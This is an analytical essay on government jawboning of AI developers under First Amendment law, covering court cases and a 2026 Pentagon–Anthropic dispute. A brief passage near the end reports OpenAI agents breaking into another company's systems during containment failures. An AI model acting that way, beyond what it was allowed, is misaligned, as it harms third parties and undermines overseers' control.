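In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, Judge Posner (2015) ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring the card companies to cut off Backpage. Dart had no authority over the companies, but he could urge other agencies to investigate them, and Posner considered that enough to make his pressure coercive. Even an empty threat would have counted as coercion. Visa swore that it had never felt threatened. Posner did not believe this, partly because one Visa employee had written to another that the sheriff's messages could "easily be taken for blackmail". Private citizens had also complained to the companies about Backpage, but their complaints had not led the companies to cut it off.

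Posner explained that Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff because dropping Backpage cost them almost nothing, while a prosecution or a wave of bad press might have cost them a lot. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was $135 million, and the two companies together took in more than $22 billion. Much the same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Posner also warned judges against accepting a company's claim that it had changed its mind on principle, since officials could then hide any threat inside a moral denunciation. An AI developer that gives in to officials can nearly always describe the concession as its own safety decision.

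### The gun lobby's insurers

Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurance. In 2017 she began investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that month and told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she published letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms eventually paid fines ranging from $1.3 million to $7 million and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programs, including lawful ones.

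The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). At that stage it had to assume the NRA's account was true, so it did not decide whether Vullo had made the threat. If she had, the Court held, it did not matter that she framed it as an offer of leniency or that the policies were illegal. A regulator may punish a violation but may not use it to suppress someone's opinions. Vullo was still free to condemn the NRA as harshly as she liked. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that voters are the main check on what officials say, but a poor check on threats made in private meetings.

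A separate opinion by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson bears most directly on AI safety. She wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. A court must also find that the coercion suppressed someone's speech or punished them for it. Kennedy's campaign against the steel companies, for example, was about as coercive as informal pressure gets, but it concerned prices, not speech, so *Bantam Books*, which the Court decided ten months later, would not have helped the companies.

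Despite its victory, the NRA did not get damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The judges pointed to the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's own rights, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

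### What judges look at

Several federal appeals courts use the same four factors to tell a threat from an attempt to persuade:

1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. Whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient.
3. Whether the recipient perceived a threat.
4. Whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor decides a case. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found the line hard to draw and often have to examine all the circumstances. The New York appeals court's first ruling on Vullo shows how the list of factors can mislead. The court examined her letters separately from the Lloyd's meeting, found their tone even-handed, and concluded that she was only expressing a view. Someone who had been in that meeting would have read the same letters as a reminder of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch cautioned lower courts that the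 factors are only guideposts.

The context would matter just as much for an AI developer. A judge might see nothing wrong with a polite call asking OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but might consider it coercive after learning that the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline two weeks before the call.

### Proving that the pressure caused the harm

A plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring the case, which requires showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. If the company that officials pressed does not sue, this is very difficult for anyone else to show.

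In 2021, Biden administration officials repeatedly pressed Facebook and other platforms to remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. One wrote to Facebook that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Two states and five social media users sued, and in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that none of them had standing to seek an injunction. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it. Because an injunction governs future conduct, they also had to show that this would probably happen again. But the platforms had their own rules against medical misinformation, and Facebook had tightened its rules before the White House contacted it. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to meeting these requirements,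 but the pressure had mostly subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

Suppose a platform would have removed 90 posts under its own rules, but official pressure makes it remove 100. If nobody can tell which ten removals the officials caused, each of the 100 users can show only a 10% chance that the officials were responsible for theirs, and none of them can win in court. Officials could therefore suppress a good deal of speech without any one user being able to prove that the pressure caused their post to be removed.

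In *Murthy v Missouri*, the six justices in the majority expressed no view on whether the officials had coerced anyone. The three dissenters called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", according to the Louisiana Attorney General. The advocacy group Free Press therefore reads too much into the decision in *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024), which welcomes it as support for the government's responsibility to protect the public from misinformation. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that backdoor censorship had become much harder to challenge.

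The *Murthy* plaintiffs settled in March 2026. The court-approved agreement bars three federal health and cybersecurity agencies from threatening five social networks with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Officials may still give the networks information and call posts wrong. The Free Speech Center calls the ban permanent, but Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts. One of the three agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also helps run the government's work on frontier models under the June 2 executive order, but the settlement doesn't cover what it says to OpenAI.

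A Chicago case shows that plaintiffs can still win. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people shared sightings of immigration agents, and Kreisau Group made an app for sharing similar information. In October 2025, after hearing from the Justice Department, Facebook removed the group and Apple removed the app. Attorney General Pam Bondi then posted that Facebook had acted after her department's outreach, according to AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment*. She had also said on television that the creator of a similar app "better watch out", according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The order required the government to notify Meta and Apple of it (U.S. District Court, 2026).

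Bondi's post provided the kind of evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked, much as Dart's press release had for Backpage. Officials are harder to sue when they don't publicize their successes.

### How much room officials need

Scholars who worry about jawboning disagree about what makes it wrong. Bambauer argues in *Against Jawboning* that the legitimacy of informal pressure should depend on whether deeper limits, such as the First Amendment, restrict what the government could do by law. On this view, an official should not press a bookshop to stop selling a book that Congress could not ban. Asking for a safety test is less troubling if Congress could require one, though Bambauer still objects to threats that go beyond an official's authority.

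Lakier puts more weight on how officials use the powers they have. She told Platformer that the question is whether an official uses a legal power "as a cudgel" to make companies suppress speech that the government could not suppress directly. In her view, a regulator with clear authority can be the worst offender, because companies have the most reason to fear such a regulator.

Those who stress officials' need to speak have a good practical point, because companies often want to hear from the government. Early in the pandemic, Facebook asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for reliable information to post. If every call from a powerful agency counted as coercion, the FBI could hardly warn a developer that spies were trying to steal its model weights. Vullo argued similarly that a ruling against her would stifle government speech and hamper enforcement. Sotomayor replied that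 the Court was forbidding only coercive threats aimed at speech.

That reply protects an official who is careful about her words, but it does less to reassure the person she is talking to. A company with a contract renewal pending may hear an unstated threat, whether or not the official intended one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency guarded against this when it passed on reports of election misinformation, typically telling platforms that it would take no action, favorable or unfavorable, based on what they decided.

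### Missouri's complaint about the chatbots

Letters from Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 show how the law works when officials object to a model's output. The companies' chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers "deeply misleading" and demanded internal documents, including everything about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a curated response. Adi Robertson of The Verge, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the demand could cover nearly all the paperwork on how a company trains its models.

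Three of the four factors point toward coercion. Bailey's tone was accusatory, and he spoke of "AI-generated propaganda". He had authority because his office enforces Missouri's consumer-protection law. He also referred to consequences by suggesting that the companies might have broken that law. The fourth factor, how the companies perceived the letters, is uncertain because they did not say publicly. The companies would easily have had standing to sue because Bailey wrote to them directly. In *Murthy*, where he was a lead plaintiff, his state failed to establish standing.

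The best argument for Bailey is that companies have no right to lie about their products. If a developer advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favor one party, a state could reasonably sue for false advertising. But Bailey would have to identify a claim that the company made to its customers and prove it false. A ranking of presidents by antisemitism is an opinion, and no court could check it as it could a claim about a car's fuel consumption. In Lakier's view, Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to use it to change how products talk about the president.

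This all assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the courts have not settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide. One argument against protection is that nobody at OpenAI writes the individual answers. But developers train their models to answer in some ways rather than others, and people read the answers for information and opinion, as they would a newspaper. The case for protection seems strongest when an official objects to a political opinion, because the official is then plainly trying to control what people read about politics.

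### Design and release

Officials who worry about safety usually ask a company to block help with hacking, add a filter, or delay a launch, and seldom ask it to change an opinion. The First Amendment probably protects developers against the first three demands to very different degrees.

| What the official demands | Strength of a free-speech claim |
|---|---|
| Change how the chatbot describes a politician | Strong, if courts treat outputs as speech |
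| Withdraw a research paper about the model | Strong |
| Refuse to write working attack code | Weak, because the code is mostly a tool |
| Test the model before release | Weak, unless the test covers opinions |
| Limit who can use a hosted model | Uncertain, and weaker if the reason is hacking |
| Keep the model's weights unpublished | Uncertain |

The closest precedents on release come from older software cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, which export rules barred without a license. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked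 DVDs, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock them.

A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. They consist of billions of numbers, and although researchers study them, most people who download them want to run the model. Fable's customers received only answers, not the weights, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have to argue that taking a model offline suppresses everything it would have written.

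A court might well rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. By analogy, an official who wants a model offline because it can break into hospitals' computer systems is regulating a danger, and the loss of the model's answers is a side effect. His legal position would be much weaker if he wanted it offline because its maker had criticized the president.

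Design falls between outputs and release. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expressive. A developer's decision about which requests its model should refuse looks similar, at least when the refusals reflect a view about politics or morals. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the choice is still human expression once a company hands it to an AI. A filter that blocks malware has even less to do with expression.

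### When no speech is at stake

If a safety demand doesn't affect speech, the company has to look for protection elsewhere. The most basic limit is that officials need legal authority to give orders. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. But if Truman had only asked the owners to settle with the union and they had agreed, there would have been no order to challenge.

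The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts strike down an agency's action if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. The action usually has to be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A phone call from an agency normally meets neither condition. The act does not apply to the president, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), and courts generally don't treat his close advisers as an agency either. The act therefore almost certainly did not cover the White House's request to OpenAI.

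Even a binding order may escape this kind of review. The Export Control Reform Act, one of the two powers Lutnick cited against Anthropic, exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A challenger could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statute. But judges accept the second argument only in extreme cases, so a challenger might have found it harder than it looks to win by questioning whether access to Fable counts as an export.

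A request that the company obeys is even harder to challenge. The company could say officials forced it, but it will need their goodwill for its next model. Its customers would face the problem that defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because the company can say it wanted more time for testing anyway. The dispute may also be over before a judge rules. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted only a few weeks. Even in the Chicago case, which moved quickly, the plaintiffs got an injunction seven weeks after asking for one, according to dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

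A plaintiff seeking damages would not need to show that the pressure will recur, because, as the *Murthy* majority observed, the suit would concern past harm. But Vullo was a state official, and the law that allows such suits against state officials has no equivalent for federal ones. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man seek damages from a federal agent for retaliating against his speech. Someone harmed by a White House phone call may therefore be too late for an injunction and unable to seek compensation.

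### The Mythos request under the four factors

The White House's April 2026 opposition to wider access to Mythos is a useful test because it was an ordinary private request, with no reported deadline or order.

| Factor | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Officials told Anthropic privately that they disagreed with its plan | Their words, and whether they sounded like a request or an instruction |
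| Authority | The government had export controls, and the Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Whether the officials who spoke to Anthropic could influence either |
| Perceived threat | Anthropic described the talks as collaborative and seems to have waited about five weeks | What its executives said to each other |
| Consequences | No reported threat | Whether anyone mentioned contracts, export controls or the court case |

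Only the authority factor clearly favors a finding of coercion. Anthropic's friendly description of the talks proves little, as Visa's sworn statement showed, and internal emails could completely change this assessment. They could also show that Anthropic hesitated over some of the new partners for its own reasons. It had restricted Mythos before any reported objection from the White House, so an organization still waiting for access would struggle to prove that officials caused the delay.

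Jackson's point creates a bigger obstacle. The officials wanted to limit who could use a powerful hacking tool and to protect the government's own share of the computing power. Neither aim has much to do with anyone's opinions. Anthropic would need evidence that the officials were really punishing it for its public positions, a claim like the one it has made in its lawsuit over the supply-chain designation. On the public facts, a court would probably find the request lawful.

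The June 12 ultimatum looks far more coercive, especially if Anthropic is right that officials gave the company 90 minutes and no explanation. But the officials' stated concern was again hacking, so even clear proof of a threat would not have been enough for a First Amendment claim.

Whether a request is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is lawful, and the courts' tests leave out much of what matters to legitimacy. A judge applying the four factors doesn't ask whether the danger was real, whether officials had evidence of it, or whether they asked the company's rivals to do the same. The two reasons for the Mythos request are probably equally lawful, though only one concerned public danger. An official could also break the law for a good purpose. If he threatened a scientific journal with a baseless prosecution to stop it from publishing a method for making a dangerous virus,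 he might well violate the First Amendment, but many people would still approve of the threat.

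## Whether the power stays confined to safety

An agency that can hold up contracts until a developer tests its model can also hold them up to get almost anything else, and critics of jawboning expect officials to eventually use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. Their main evidence is a dispute that began months before the argument over Fable, in which Defense Department officials pressed Anthropic to be less careful.

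### Two limits on Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a version with looser terms than other customers get. It could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

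In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

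Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

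Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and called the people who run it "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

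The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk analysis dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The department first argues that Congress and the president should decide what the military may do, because voters can replace them. A company's terms of service add restrictions that nobody voted for. If an aircraft maker sold the Air Force bombers on condition that they not be used against certain lawful targets, few people would defend the arrangement. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call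 them in real time to get an exception to a limit. There might be no time to call during an attack.

The department also argued that it could not rely on Claude. Anthropic trains its models to follow principles as well as instructions, and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. A new version might therefore carry a hidden restriction that testers miss. Ending the department's own contract would not solve this, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief on the government's side in the appeal, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

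The argument about who should make military decisions is persuasive, and Amodei conceded most of it when he wrote that the department makes them, not private companies. It gives the department a good reason to buy from another company. Hegseth said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic.

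The evidence that Claude was unreliable is weaker. The refusals that the government cited most came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The complaint about interference in a military operation rested on one remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The department tests each new version before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has installed it.

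Hidden flaws are a problem with every developer's models. The department could reply that only Anthropic had said it opposed certain lawful missions. But a supplier that states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one that keeps them to itself, and a company planning sabotage would have had little reason to announce its objections.

### Two courts

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. A 2010 statute lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier to sabotage them. The other, from 2018, more broadly covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, and it sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

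On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction blocking the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that these measures went far beyond what the department needed to keep control of its own operations. According to EFF, the digital rights group, she called punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But she did not require the department to keep using Claude.

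The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so it stayed in force while the other designation was on hold. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict.

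Lin heard final arguments in her case on July 30. She asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached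 the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic fair notice and had broken the 2010 law. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

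Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under the 2018 law. He found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

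The wording of the two laws explains some of the difference. A company that argues openly over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary bent on sabotage, but somewhat easier to describe as "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The courts also reviewed different measures, as the appeals court considered only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. But the courts do disagree about motive. Katsas contrasted the contract dispute with Anthropic's general views on regulation, while Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the department during that dispute. Lin's account fits the memo and the two social media posts better.

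On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

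### Changing suppliers and punishing one

Both courts accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier. Most of the dispute is about everything else it did.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude | The department | Lawful if the department follows ordinary contracting rules |
| Exclude Claude under the 2018 law | The department and contractors working for it | Upheld 2–1, with a request for rehearing pending |
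| Designate Anthropic under the 2010 law | Suppliers of national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Order every agency to drop Anthropic | Civilian agencies as well as the military | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Bar contractors from any dealings with Anthropic | Private companies, even in unrelated business | Unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |

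The last few measures greatly increased the threat. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

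A buyer that walks away has to settle for its second choice, which discourages it from making unreasonable demands. Hegseth's order to contractors would have put most of the losses on Anthropic and its other customers, so the department could make a demand without risking much itself.

Groups that rarely agree objected to this. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) told the appeals court that the government was imposing conditions "outside relevant contracting" and threatening the free market. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), a free-speech group, objected in a joint brief to Lin in June with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association.

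The groups first argued that Claude's safeguards express its developers' values, so the government cannot make Anthropic remove them, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. They also argued that the designation was open retaliation for Anthropic's beliefs and public statements. They acknowledged in a footnote that the Pentagon generally has leeway over whom it hires. But they still considered the end of the contract suspect, because the government may not punish speech by withdrawing a benefit, even one that nobody is entitled to.

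The retaliation argument is much stronger, and Lin based her First Amendment ruling on it. The first argument has a factual problem, because the two disputed limits were in the contract rather than in the model. Some supporters of AI safety would also dislike its implications, because if a safeguard is speech, a law that requires developers to build one into their models may be compelled speech. The brief itself cites a scholar who thinks a law dictating a model's principles could be viewed that way. A court that fully accepted the argument would protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, but it might also stop Congress from requiring careless developers to add safeguards.

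On the surveillance limit, EFF points out that agencies can buy large amounts of personal data and that AI can combine these records to infer someone's religion or politics. The Pentagon's case leaves this out. If the law has not caught up, "all lawful uses" may include things that most voters would want to forbid. EFF would rather have Congress protect privacy than leave the job to companies, but it thinks companies should be free to set their own limits until Congress acts.

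### The order on "woke AI"

Trump had already tried to influence what models say. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these rules, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

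As written, the order sets requirements for the models the government buys. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and it lets vendors comply partly by disclosing material such as the standing instructions they give a model. It does not punish a company's other customers.

But neutrality has no agreed test, so an official who dislikes an answer can call it biased, as Missouri's attorney general did that same month over the ranking of presidents. Developers also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a developer that adjusts its model's answers to please federal buyers may change what the public reads too. The developer could build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did for national security work, though this costs money.

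The order is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, but it bears on who should test models for safety. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration asked CAISI, which examines American models for dangerous abilities, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Checking foreign models for propaganda is defensible, but CAISI already had one assignment about political content, and a later administration could give it others.

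### Executives who talk about danger

Officials have also grown impatient with executives who warn the public about their own products, Axios reported on October 24, 2026, under the headline "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up".

Officials' impatience is understandable. When an executive calls his product dangerous while selling it, officials have to answer the public's questions, and Sacks is not alone in suspecting that some of the alarm is marketing. An official who merely voices that suspicion is expressing an opinion, and reported impatience is far from a threat.

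But the request would be strange for a government that cares about safety. Officials depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose, and the public depends on it even more. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April gave software companies and smaller banks a reason to look for weaknesses in their systems. If executives say less, companies like these may not learn of the next threat until they are attacked.

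Unlike the release of a model, an executive's warning about AI is plainly speech on a public question. If an official asked a company to stop giving such warnings and backed the request with a threat, the company would have a much stronger claim than OpenAI had over GPT-5.6.

After February, executives don't need an explicit threat to feel pressure. In his memo, Michael had counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk the company posed. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work for major AI firms warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about catastrophic misuse. They have an interest in their own freedom to speak, but they are also the people most likely to notice a danger first.

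### Whether officials singled out Anthropic in June

Given the Pentagon's behavior, the June export controls can look like further punishment of Anthropic. The administration was still fighting the company in court at the time. It gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request, and in Anthropic's tests weaker models found the same flaws that Fable did.

A good deal of evidence points the other way. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the officials who acted on it were mainly from the White House, the Treasury and Commerce, not the Defense Department. Parts of the government had also been on good terms with the company. According to the Northern District of California, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on April 17, and news reports around that time said the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. Lin thought such cooperation made the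 supply-chain designation look insincere. The same reasoning makes a government-wide grudge less likely.

Officials also restrained companies that were friendlier to Trump. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had supported his deregulation asked for formal rules after officials restricted Anthropic and OpenAI. They considered the improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed. Officials may have treated the two companies differently simply because OpenAI did what they asked and Anthropic let a deadline pass.

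The order itself is weak evidence of motive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a grudge affected the decision. Officials often escalate when a company refuses them, so suppose an order was 60% likely without a grudge and 80% likely with one. Learning of the order should then raise the 30% to only about 36%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever officials would probably have reacted similarly to any company that refused.

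Better evidence would come from a rival that released an equally capable model with a similar bypass and turned down a similar request, but there was none in June. The containment failures later that summer are a rough substitute. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and no order like the June directive is publicly known to have followed. But Anthropic also disclosed serious failures that summer, and there are no reports that it received such an order for them.

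The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely worried about Fable, and that months of hostility made them less willing to listen to Anthropic's answers. The suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos gave them a reason to act against Anthropic that did not apply to other developers. It would help to know whether anyone in the government tested rival models before June 12. If officials knew that those models could do the same things and acted only against Anthropic, the security explanation would be much weaker.

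### What would confine the power

The 2010 law that Hegseth used already contained safeguards. It required him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less drastic would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. His letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then trying to get Anthropic to sign a contract.

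A statute did not stop officials from misusing the power, but it gave a judge a standard for judging their conduct, and Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after it sued. If Hegseth had privately asked contractors to avoid Anthropic, he would not have been required to make the findings he omitted.

The appeals court's ruling shows the effect of broader terms in a law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. An AI safety law that did not define danger would have the same defect.

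A law could better confine the power to safety by naming the dangers it covers, as Anthropic's draft bill does, and by excluding a company's opinions and contract terms. It could also bar anyone negotiating with a developer from judging how dangerous that developer's models are. Any restriction should cover only the product and use that create the danger. If Claude is unfit to guide weapons, the military can keep it out of weapons while a Food and Drug Administration contractor continues to use it.

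Without waiting for Congress, officials could also test comparable models from a company's rivals before restricting its model, and explain any difference in treatment. In an emergency, they could do this within days of acting. If the Commerce Department had done this in June, results that matched Anthropic's would have been awkward for it, but different results would have dispelled much of the suspicion.

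All of these safeguards depend on a company being willing to refuse. If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms on February 26, it would have had no designation to challenge, and no judge would have read Michael's memo. Anthropic was able to fight because the department was a small part of its business. A startup that relied on one defense contract would probably have signed.

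## Whether pressure should be public or secret

Anthropic turned Hegseth down in public, so a judge and everyone else could examine the Pentagon's reasons. When a company quietly agrees to a private request, outsiders usually learn of it only if someone talks to a reporter. That happened in late 2026, when officials used both private requests and public warnings to address the risk that AI might break some of the encryption protecting the internet.

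### The pause and the warning

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a common method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that somebody multiplied together. Quantum computers may one day solve such problems, so the US standards agency has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematics.

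In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal it.

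VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had stopped at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). Google's research came to a near standstill in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had paused some of this work. Two days later the NSA issued a public warning, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. The agency advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice. The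 NSA also published guidance on making the change, and that night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

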